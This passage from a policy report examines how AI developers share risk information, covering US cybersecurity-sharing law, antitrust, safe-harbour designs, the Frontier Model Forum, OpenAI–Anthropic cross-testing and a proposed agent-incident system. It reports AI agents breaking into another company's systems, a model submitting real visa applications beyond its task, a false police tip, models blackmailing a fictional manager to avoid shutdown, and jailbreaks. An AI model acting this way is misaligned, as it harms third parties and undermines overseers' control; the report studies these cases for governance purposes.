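They also warn that they oversimplify by dividing companies into those that cooperate and those that do not. A company may share only part of what it knows, or fail to share a flaw because it never looked for it. Companies also care about more than profit. Employees may want to warn a rival because they do not want anyone to get hurt, which makes sharing more likely than one would expect from profit alone.

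The most important omission is the effect on everyone outside the two companies. Excluding a developer that withholds information may be a good way to discipline it, but it also leaves that developer's users exposed to flaws that other developers know about. If a flaw could help someone make a biological weapon, the other developers would probably have to warn the excluded developer anyway, which would make the threat of exclusion much weaker.

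The public may also need a warning that no company would gain by sending. Suppose telling a rival costs a company 12, the warning is worth 10 to the rival, and it spares other people harm worth 100. Two companies would lose by exchanging such warnings, however patient they were and however closely they monitored each other, because each warning costs the sender more than it is worth to the recipient. A government could make reporting compulsory, but Laube and Böhme, whose work Naghizadeh and Liu summarise, found that compulsory reporting of security breaches to an authority benefits society only under certain conditions, which include low disclosure costs.

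## Legal protection for those who share

Congress can limit what others may do with a warning, though it cannot remove every disadvantage of sending one. In 2015 it passed a law that protects companies from lawsuits and some other consequences of sharing information about cyberattacks. The law covers only part of what AI developers might want to tell each other. It is harder to decide whether they should have their own safe harbour, a legal promise of no penalty or a smaller one for those who share under stated conditions, because a developer's warning may also be evidence for someone its model has harmed.

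### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind Automated Indicator Sharing, lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with governments. Under the Act, an indicator can describe a weakness as well as an attack. The Act applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) calls this wording critical because it assures companies that sharing will not expose them to crippling litigation under other laws.

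The Act gives five main protections to a bank that shares the address of an attacker's server. The table follows the Act's text. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) and WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) also summarise the Act.

| Protection | What it does for the bank | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
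| Liability | Nobody can successfully sue the bank for sharing the address | Covers monitoring and sharing, but not the use of defensive measures |
| Antitrust | Banks can exchange the address without breaking competition law | Excludes prices, costs, customer lists and competitive plans |
| Public records | Nobody can get the address from the government through a freedom of information request | A court can still order the bank to produce its own records |
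| Legal privilege | The bank can give the government its lawyers' analysis without losing the right to keep it out of court | Creates no new privilege, and does not cover analysis given to other companies |
| Regulators' use | Regulators cannot use the information to take action against the bank's lawful activities | They can use it when writing cybersecurity rules, and prosecutors can use it against some serious crimes |

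The limit on liability protection matters if the bank blocks the wrong address and cuts its customers off from hundreds of innocent websites. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says the protection covers "protective actions". WilmerHale, a law firm, reads the relevant section more narrowly, noting that it omits the operation of defensive measures. On that reading, the Act would not stop the websites' owners from suing the bank.

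Legal privilege covers confidential legal advice, but not a log that an engineer keeps as part of her ordinary work.

To qualify for protection, the bank must share for a cybersecurity purpose and remove personal information unrelated to the threat. It generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to be protected from lawsuits when it shares with the federal government. An AI developer that emailed a warning to NIST, the standards institute whose staff test advanced models, might therefore lose protection from lawsuits but keep the other protections.

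The Act does not require anyone to share a warning or to act on one. If a second bank ignores the address and the attacker gets in, the bank's customers would need another law to hold it responsible.

### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress gave the Act a life of ten years and has since extended it for a few months at a time.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired | |
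| 12 November 2025 | A law ending the government shutdown restored it | 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The Act expired again | |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed an extension that also covered the earlier gap | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress included the Act in a stopgap funding law | 11 December 2026 |

The first two extensions left the protections unchanged, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*.

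Companies could still share information during the lapses, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explains, but they could no longer rely on the Act's protections. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act companies might share less and the market for cybersecurity services might collapse. The first lapse lasted six weeks and appears to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*.

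Six weeks is a short test, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections retroactively. But many participants left Automated Indicator Sharing after 2020, while the Act was still in force. Some companies may need legal protection before they share information, but protection alone does not ensure that they will.

In early December 2026 the Act was days from expiring again. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House of Representatives had put a ten-year extension into its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version had none. Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long extension only with new limits on CISA, the cybersecurity agency, whose past work he regards as a threat to free speech. Thirty-five business groups want the ten-year extension,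 and senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have asked for an extension without such conditions.

Meanwhile, negotiators were discussing another stopgap funding law that would run until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. Congress could attach the Act to that law, as it did with a stopgap in September.

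Short extensions make it awkward to set up a new programme. Industry associations told Congress in July that GOLD EAGLE, a Treasury Department clearinghouse that uses AI to help find and patch software flaws, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The associations were lobbying for renewal, but they attributed this view to the administration.

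### Does the Act cover AI risks?

The Act does not specifically address AI, so a developer has to fit its finding into definitions that Congress wrote with hacking in mind. A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat. A cybersecurity threat is, roughly, an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security of a system or the information on it. The answers that follow are interpretations of how these definitions apply to AI, and a court could disagree with any of them.

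A jailbreak fits the definition best when it threatens a computer system or its data. If a jailbreak makes a company's AI assistant hand over customer records, its wording describes a method of defeating a security control. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to produce a biological weapon is a more doubtful fit, because the Act defines security controls as protecting systems and information, while the model's refusal protects people. The developer could argue that the jailbreak harms the integrity of the model. But the Act also excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service, which may be all that someone does by typing a forbidden request into a chatbot.

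**A dangerous capability found in testing** is only partly covered. If a model finds unknown flaws in the software that controls water plants, the developer can share them under the Act because each flaw is a security vulnerability. The model's ability to find more flaws is not a vulnerability in anyone's system. The developer could call it an attribute of a threat, because attackers might use the model, but no attack has happened yet. This argument fails for a biological capability, which threatens people's health rather than their computers.

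**A control incident with no attacker** may qualify, because the Act does not require a human to be behind the threat. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, so the flaws they exploited and the traces they left are probably indicators. Other control incidents are unlikely to count. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. The practice form failed to load, so the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department said that nobody had compromised its systems, which makes it hard to identify a cybersecurity threat.

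Even in the Hugging Face case, the Act protects only what is necessary to describe the threat. Other developers would also want to know how OpenAI had trained the agents, what instructions they had, and why its safeguards failed to contain them. The Act makes it fairly safe to share how the agents got in, but an account of why they tried, which is more useful for preventing the next incident, has much weaker protection.

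The House bill would add a definition of AI and deal with AI used strictly for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. This may help companies whose AI tools detect attacks and pass on warnings. It would do little to protect someone sharing information about a biological jailbreak unless Congress also widened the definition of an indicator. Some supporters of the Act have called for it to cover more types of information, but a 2025 Lawfare article argued for a simple renewal instead because Congress had so little time left.

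### What CIPAC offered and ANCHOR-CI omits

Executives also need to know what they can safely say in a meeting. From 2006, companies and federal agencies discussed threats to infrastructure in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security exempted it from a law that normally requires committees advising the government to meet in public and open their records. A power company could therefore describe a weakness in its network without revealing it to potential attackers.

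The department ended CIPAC in March 2025. Its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), followed in the summer of 2026. According to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026), it has councils for individual sectors, for threats that affect several sectors, for regions, and for industries that fit no traditional sector. AI developers could plausibly belong to a council of the last kind. ANCHOR-CI will last two years unless the secretary of homeland security extends it.

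Health-ISAC, through which hospitals and other health organisations share warnings, objects that the filing establishing ANCHOR-CI omits CIPAC's liability protections, which industry valued most. Those protections let executives discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory exposure, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government must address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

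It is less clear how much protection companies have lost. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets the department create such councils and exempt them from the rules on open meetings, but it does not provide immunity from lawsuits or antitrust law. CIPAC may have protected its members mainly by keeping their discussions private and having officials present, which made it harder to accuse them of a conspiracy. But executives who believe they have lost their protection will probably share less, even if that protection was weaker than they thought.

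### Can rival AI developers compare notes?

US antitrust law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Exchanging information can help companies reach such an agreement, and it can be evidence that they have one. If AI developers told each other what they planned to charge next year, for example, each could raise its prices with less fear that the others would undercut it.

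In April 2014, before companies had the exemption in the 2015 Act, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cybersecurity threats. Such information is usually very technical and differs from information about prices, output or business plans. A bank that learns the address of a malicious server cannot use it to work out what a rival will charge for a mortgage. The agencies would still look at the purpose of an exchange, what the companies shared and how the exchange was likely to affect competition.

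The table applies this reasoning to AI developers. The levels of risk are estimates, not official ratings.

| What one developer tells another | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a jailbreak | Low | Helps the other developer fix a flaw and reveals nothing about prices |
| Accounts and payment cards used by a criminal group | Low | Identifies attackers, as long as the list leaves out ordinary customers |
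| A dangerous capability of an unreleased model | Moderate | May reveal how advanced the model is and how soon it will be ready |
| The cost of running a safety filter | High | Helps the other developer predict prices |
| The planned release date of a model | High | Lets companies time their releases to avoid competing |

Developers can lower the antitrust risk of sharing information by leaving out commercial details and limiting who receives the rest. A company's security staff can test a jailbreak without telling the people who set the company's prices. The Frontier Model Forum designed its sharing system to comply with antitrust law.

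The 2014 statement is about cybersecurity, so it does not directly cover a warning that a model can help make a biological weapon. It also describes only how two federal agencies look at information sharing. State attorneys general and private companies can bring their own antitrust cases, and a private company that wins can recover three times its losses. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less guidance on anything the 2014 statement does not cover.

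Sharing information about a risk is also legally different from agreeing what to do about it. Two developers can probably lawfully tell each other that their models are good at breaking into networks. If they then agree to delay both models by six months, customers have fewer products to choose from, and a court might object even though the companies wanted to prevent harm. Common safety standards, such as those planned under the White House accord, can be lawful, but smaller rivals might complain if the largest companies chose standards that only they could afford to meet.

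Sharing purely technical information may also raise prices, as in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, so a regulator would have to weigh that effect against the benefit of safer products.

Developers could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2000 the department gave a favourable answer to an electricity industry research institute that wanted to help companies exchange cybersecurity information. A similar letter about AI would be useful for sharing information about capabilities of concern, which existing guidance covers least, although it would not prevent private lawsuits.

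### Should a candid report be evidence?

A company may worry less about antitrust than about someone using its own warning against it. Hoefer points out that the details that help other developers most, such as what the engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, are also the ones a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want.

Suppose an AI agent tries to escape its test environment in March and fails. An engineer writes a report that recommends tighter restrictions. Her company shares the report with its rivals but delays the restrictions. In June a similar agent escapes and deletes a hospital's appointment records. The hospital sues, and the March report is its best evidence that the company could have foreseen the damage.

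A lawyer who foresaw that lawsuit might have told the engineer in March to leave out the recommendation, or to write nothing. The company's rivals would then have learned less, and its own managers might not have understood the danger. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or legal liability. The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, believes that efforts to gather safety data are probably stuck unless companies get their lawyers and engineers to work together better. GovAI wants governments to encourage candid, early reporting. Aviation's relief from penalties shows that a safe harbour can attract many reports.

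The hospital, however, never agreed to give up its evidence so that AI developers could learn from each other. If the law kept the March report and its contents secret, the hospital might have to bear the loss itself. A developer would also have less reason to prevent harm if it could escape liability by reporting a problem and then ignoring it. Regulators might be unable to act against a company that had received the same warning three times.

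Companies sometimes disclose their failures without a safe harbour. For example, Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications. But that case caused little damage, and outsiders can't count the failures that companies keep secret.

The case for legal protection seems strongest for near misses, because no victim needs compensation. But a near-miss report can become important evidence later, as the March report in the example did once a similar agent caused harm. A safe harbour for near misses therefore has to deal with companies that report a problem and do nothing about it.

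### How to design a safe harbour

One option is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyberattacks, does this for the reports it requires. Courts may not admit as evidence these reports or any documents that a company created solely to prepare them, but the company's other records are not protected. Under a similar rule, the hospital could not use a report the developer wrote for a sharing forum, but it could still demand the agent's logs and the engineers' emails, and question the engineers under oath.

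This would preserve most of the hospital's case, but the hospital would have to pay experts to reconstruct what the report might have explained in two pages. If the developer had deleted the logs, the hospital would have no case. Under voluntary US guidance from October 2026, developers should preserve evidence and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The company might want more reassurance than this, because its lawyers would still worry about the emails.

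A law can also protect developers only if they report problems quickly and fix them. The developer in the example would lose its protection because it put off the work that its own engineer had recommended. It is hard to decide when the time allowed for reporting should start. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, according to Hoefer. The company detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October. That is fairly quick counting from detection, but the police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Counting from detection is fairer to a company that could not have known earlier, but it also rewards companies for not looking for problems. Legislators could deal with this by protecting only companies that monitor their agents properly.

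The Frontier Model Forum adds that deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies have to explain the cause before they have found it. A short first notice, followed by a fuller account, would avoid this. The repair condition needs some flexibility too, because developers can rarely prove that they have eliminated a jailbreak or an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions. A law could require reasonable steps, such as restricting the agent's access until tests show an improvement.

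A third design would bar regulators from using a report in enforcement but leave the hospital free to use it in court. This would help a company that mainly fears fines but do little for one that fears lawsuits. If the bar covered everything a company reported, a reckless company could avoid punishment by reporting first. Regulators should remain free to act on evidence they find elsewhere, and the bar should not cover deliberate or reckless conduct.

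The designs work better together. Keeping the report out of court would give engineers some freedom to explain what went wrong, and the hospital could still use other records to prove its case. If that protection depended on repair, a company that shared a warning and then ignored it would lose the protection. Limits on enforcement are easiest to justify for near misses, because regulators have much to learn from them and usually less harm to punish. Outside researchers and whistleblowers need different protections, because they risk lawsuits or dismissal for reporting someone else's failures.

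The Frontier Model Forum's objection to information-sharing systems that trigger reporting duties applies to safe harbours too. Legislators can address it by making the event itself, rather than a message about it, trigger the duty to report. The developer could then tell its rivals about the failed escape in March without starting a reporting deadline. The successful escape in June would start one, whether or not the developer had told anyone. A message to a private forum should also not count as a report to the government, because a company could then meet its legal duty without informing any official.

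## Sharing among AI developers

The largest AI developers exchange some information about risks even though no safe harbour covers all of it. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. Two of its members have also tested each other's models, and three have exchanged information about rivals that copy them. In August 2026 a separate group started by the chip maker Nvidia proposed a wider system for reporting failures of AI agents.

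### What the Forum's agreement allows

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 and asked it to create a trusted way to share information about risks. The information-sharing agreement took another 20 months. For about a year the Forum worked with the companies' experts and lawyers on what to share and how to protect it legally, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also tried an easier kind of sharing, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. The two companies gave up little, because they were publishing the information anyway.

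Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024, and all six members signed the agreement. It covers only vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern that are specific to the most advanced AI. Its purpose is to manage serious risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum doesn't list what the agreement excludes, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

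| Category | Covered | Probably not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent | A prompt that makes a shop's chatbot swear at customers |
| Threats | A group trying to get into a developer's unreleased model | A fake invoice sent to the developer's accountants |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to break into well-defended networks | A model's habit of giving poor legal advice |

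The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security. If one member shares 50 prompts that get its model to help with a biological weapon, another member may test its own model with them, generate training examples from them so that the model learns to refuse, improve its filters and search its logs for people using similar prompts. It may also use them in safety research, internal policies and plans for responding to an attack. None of the nine uses would cover telling customers that the first company's model is less safe.

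Such limits work better for jailbreaks than for capabilities, because a jailbreak is of little commercial use to a rival. But if a company reveals that a new training method made its model much better at finding software flaws, a rival's engineers can't forget that the method works. They might be allowed to use it to build a tool for defenders, and the same work could also improve the product they sell.

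The Forum has built legal and technical systems that it says keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has published little about how they work. Its descriptions of the agreement mention no deadline for sharing, no minimum contribution and no penalty for members that receive information but share none, so nothing obvious prevents free-riding.

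The agreement's three categories also leave out near misses, even though the Forum recommends sharing them voluntarily. A member could report that a model is able to escape a test environment, because the Forum counts autonomy as a possible capability of concern. It is less clear whether the agreement covers the details of an actual escape, such as what instructions the agent had, which alarm failed and how long the staff took to notice. Other developers would need those details to prevent similar escapes.

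### What members say they have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had successfully shared the information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker, such as a question about how a virus spreads between cells. If six companies differ widely on which of these prompts to answer, attackers can take their questions to the most permissive one, so it helps for the companies to agree on difficult cases.

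All of these results are self-reported, and the Forum gives no figures. Outsiders don't know how many warnings members have sent, whether one company sent most of them, how long a company typically waits before telling the others, or how many warnings led to a fix. None of the examples in the update involves a dangerous capability, which is the category companies have the strongest commercial reason to keep to themselves.

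The Forum could publish some totals without helping attackers. Similar totals showed how heavily Automated Indicator Sharing depended on single contributors. Because the Forum has only six members, it would have to ensure that a total didn't reveal which company had problems in a given month. Annual totals for the whole group would probably be safe.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described the agreement to a congressional subcommittee in June but gave no figures for it (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He argued that the newest models' hacking abilities should not have surprised anyone, because such abilities had been improving steadily for nearly two years. He suggested that officials were caught off guard because few of them were following the trend. He recommended strengthening existing channels, including the Forum's, which he said would be faster than creating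 new institutions.

He is probably right about the speed. But the Forum had existed for almost three years by then, and its mandate included sharing information with governments. If officials were still surprised, that could equally mean the existing channels had not worked well enough. The Forum's agreement covered only exchanges between its members, and in May the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

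### Scoring the promises of 2023

Outsiders have tried to check whether companies share information by reading the companies' public documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored the 16 companies that had made the White House commitments by 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two authors separately scored every company on every question, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

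Four of the questions concerned information sharing.

| Question | Companies that scored a point | What usually earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company share information with other companies? | 9 of 16 | Evidence of sharing beyond what is public |
| Does it share information with governments? | 2 of 16 | An agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to models |
| Has it joined a forum for sharing? | 16 of 16 | Membership of the institute's consortium |
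| Does that forum share information on risks? | 7 of 16 | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum |

The companies averaged 53% on the four questions, the same as on all 30. Every company got the point for joining a forum because it belonged to a government consortium, and without that question the average falls to 38%. But the authors found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information.

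A company that scored zero may have shared information without saying so publicly. The method is especially likely to miss confidential exchanges, because a company that handles them well may leave few public traces. The companies also had not promised to publish evidence that they were sharing information. The study therefore measures public evidence of sharing, which still matters when companies ask the public to trust their promises.

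The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This doesn't prove that joining the Forum makes a company behave better, because the members are large companies that publish a lot, and some of the promises, such as protecting model weights, were a poor fit for companies that mainly use other people's models. The scores also don't measure the effects of the Forum's agreement, which came three months after the study's cut-off date.

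### Developers outside the Forum

As of June 2026, the Forum's members were the same six companies that had signed the agreement. Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were not members. When one member warns the other five about a jailbreak that works on many models, they can protect themselves, but an attacker can still use it on the models of a developer that never received the warning. Members also miss what non-members have learned from failures of their own models.

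In February the Forum announced plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. It was still working on this in May. Adding a seventh or eighth company would close part of the gap but somewhat increase the risk of leaks.

Chinese developers are much harder to include. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export control law as well as antitrust law. Apart from the politics, the members regard some of these companies as a threat and suspect them of copying members' models. Still, warning a Chinese developer about a jailbreak might be in everyone's interest, because a model that helps people make biological weapons could hurt Americans as easily as anyone else.

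### An alliance against copying

This suspicion concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Meserole calls distillation "adversarial" when someone does it on an industrial scale with another company's model, against that company's terms of service.

A company that wants to copy the coding ability of a rival's model might open thousands of accounts under false names and use them to send the model programming problems. It would then discard the bad answers and train its own model on the rest, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Google and OpenAI published their own statements about distillation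 the same month.

Bloomberg reported in April that the three American companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts. A copier, like a criminal group, may leave similar traces with several developers. Each developer may see only a few hundred unusual accounts, but they are much easier to recognise once another company has described the pattern.

Meserole made the safety case to Congress, arguing that a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases it for anyone to download, criminals can use it without a filter to stop them. He also argued that rival states could use copied models to attack the United States. These dangers are real, especially if the copied abilities include finding flaws in software.

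The argument has weaknesses, however. A copier can add its own safeguards, and a developer that trained its model from scratch can release it without any. OpenAI, Google and Meta have themselves released models for download. Meserole points out that attackers have used a DeepSeek model that others allege was partly copied, but this doesn't show that the copying made the model more useful to them.

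The companies have an obvious commercial interest in the exchange, because one that spends billions of dollars on a model loses money if a competitor can sell something similar for a fraction of the price. If the exchange were only about safety, it would probably focus on accounts that extract hacking or biological knowledge and focus less on those that copy a model's prose style. No public information shows whether the companies make this distinction. Most likely, the exchange serves both purposes and the commercial one explains why the companies started it so readily.

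This cooperation therefore doesn't show that the companies will share more embarrassing information. A warning about a copier is the easy case in the example of developers A and B, because it helps the recipient a lot at little risk to the sender. It describes somebody else's misconduct, reveals no failure by the sender and gives an injured customer nothing to sue over. A report that the company's own agent had escaped would reveal a failure by the company and give an injured customer grounds to sue.

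Even here the companies seem unsure of the law. Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. An unnamed source in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill by September. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said at the time that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google.

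### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A developer can warn others only about problems it has noticed. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different kind of exchange, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. The models were already public, but each company switched off some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both companies published their findings on 27 August.

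| | Anthropic tested OpenAI | OpenAI tested Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Questions | Do the models flatter users, help with misuse, protect themselves from shutdown or undermine oversight? | Do the models obey the right instructions, resist jailbreaks, invent facts or deceive? |
| Main strength | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better in most tests | The models were good at following a developer's rules when a user tried to override them |
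| Main weakness | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks | The models resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy |

The last result shows why an outside comparison helps. A model that refuses to answer when unsure will rarely invent a fact but will also be less useful. Anthropic's models leaned towards refusing, while OpenAI's answered more questions and got more of them wrong. A company that measured only its own model's errors might not realise how much usefulness it had given up to avoid them, or that a competitor had made a different choice.

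Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in long simulated tasks with tools and invented characters, and found them more willing to help with misuse than OpenAI would have wanted. OpenAI learned from this how its models behaved in situations that its own staff had not designed. Developers tend to train their models against the problems they already test for, so a good score on a company's own test may reveal little about other problems.

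Both companies also learned which problems they shared. Nearly all the models, Anthropic's included, sometimes flattered users too much, and models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional manager to avoid being shut down. A company that sees such behaviour only in its own model may suspect a mistake in its training data. When a rival's model does the same, the cause is more likely to be methods that both companies use.

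The exercise had clear limits. Anthropic had more experience getting the best results from its own models than from OpenAI's, so the comparisons were not entirely fair. Neither company saw how the other had trained its models. Independent researchers could have run many of the same tests through the public service, though they would have lacked the relaxed safeguards and some of the companies' internal tests. OpenAI had also released a newer model, GPT-5, before the results came out. To prevent harm from a new model, the companies would have to test each other's models before release, which would reveal far more about their plans.

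Developers who fear that rivals will copy their models also have reason to be wary of mutual testing, because a tester has to send a rival's model many prompts and keep the answers. That same summer, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

### SAFE, a reporting system for agents

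The Forum's agreement is narrow and private. On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would be open to many more organisations and would publish some of what it learned. Nvidia had launched the Alliance on 27 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week or so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

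Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting. It is unusual for a victim to help write the rules, and Hugging Face's involvement may explain why the draft puts so much weight on telling affected organisations quickly. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, took over running the Alliance from Nvidia in September. Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invites developers, businesses that use AI, cloud companies and researchers to comment.

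Members would have to report an incident if an AI system got into another organisation's systems without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission to do so. They would also have to report some near misses. The company would keep the agent's prompts, its record of actions, the tools it used and the permissions and passwords it had, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The company would have to report an incident even if the agent's belief that it was in a simulation might explain what it did.

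The deadlines in the table come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers if their data has credibly been exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account of the facts, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on the progress of repairs |

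If a company counted from a discovery on a Thursday, it would have until the following Wednesday to send the first report. That is probably enough time to describe what the agent did but not to explain why, which is consistent with the Forum's advice against demanding a full explanation too early. The public account is less certain to appear, because the draft makes it subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. A company that expected a lawsuit could easily cite one of these as a reason not to publish.

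SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. If five members reported that agents had found passwords left in a test environment, SAFE might publish a test for the problem and a safer configuration for others to copy. One security consultant quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

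As this report uses the terms, SAFE is closer to incident reporting than to information sharing, even though joining would be voluntary. A defined event triggers a report, and most information flows one way, to SAFE's analysts. This could make SAFE more reliable than the Forum's agreement, under which each member apparently decides whether and when to share information, although a company that dislikes the duty to report can choose not to join.

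An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE follows the model of NASA's confidential reporting system and likened an agent's logs to a flight recorder, but in aviation the two are separate. NASA relies on what pilots choose to report, while investigators with legal powers obtain the flight recorder after a crash. SAFE asks companies to volunteer reports and preserve the evidence, but it has no power to demand the logs and cannot protect companies that keep them.

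The draft contains no safe harbour. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from the AI agent company TinyFish, quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". An injured party could therefore ask a court for the logs that SAFE tells members to preserve, which gives a developer's lawyers a reason to advise against joining. The Alliance is counting on security staff's existing habit of sharing. Nvidia reported very little resistance in August, though companies that opposed the idea had no reason to tell Nvidia.

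A larger problem is that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still outside the Alliance on 9 October, although Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Alliance and the Forum, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic caused the break-ins that prompted the proposal. A victim, or a member that used one of their models, could report what the model did, but neither could explain how the developer had trained it or what the developer had seen in earlier tests.

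These developers do take part in some joint projects. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all back Akrites, another Linux Foundation initiative, which coordinates repairs to open-source software. Through Akrites they help fix flaws in other people's code, whereas SAFE would ask them to describe failures of their own agents.

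They may also distrust the Alliance's motives. It promotes open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said the company wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" about new laws on AI. When asked whether members would share with rivals, he conceded that some would wonder whether sharing was best for their company, and pointed to the hundreds of organisations waiting to join. Their interest in joining isn't evidence that members will report anything, particularly since many members don't build advanced models and have little to report.

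SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments. No reports under its rules have become public.

### A standards body of the developers' own

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were meanwhile discussing a different organisation. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had started before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on companies to coordinate testing and audits. Lehane confirmed a few days later that OpenAI had been working with the other two on safety for several weeks.

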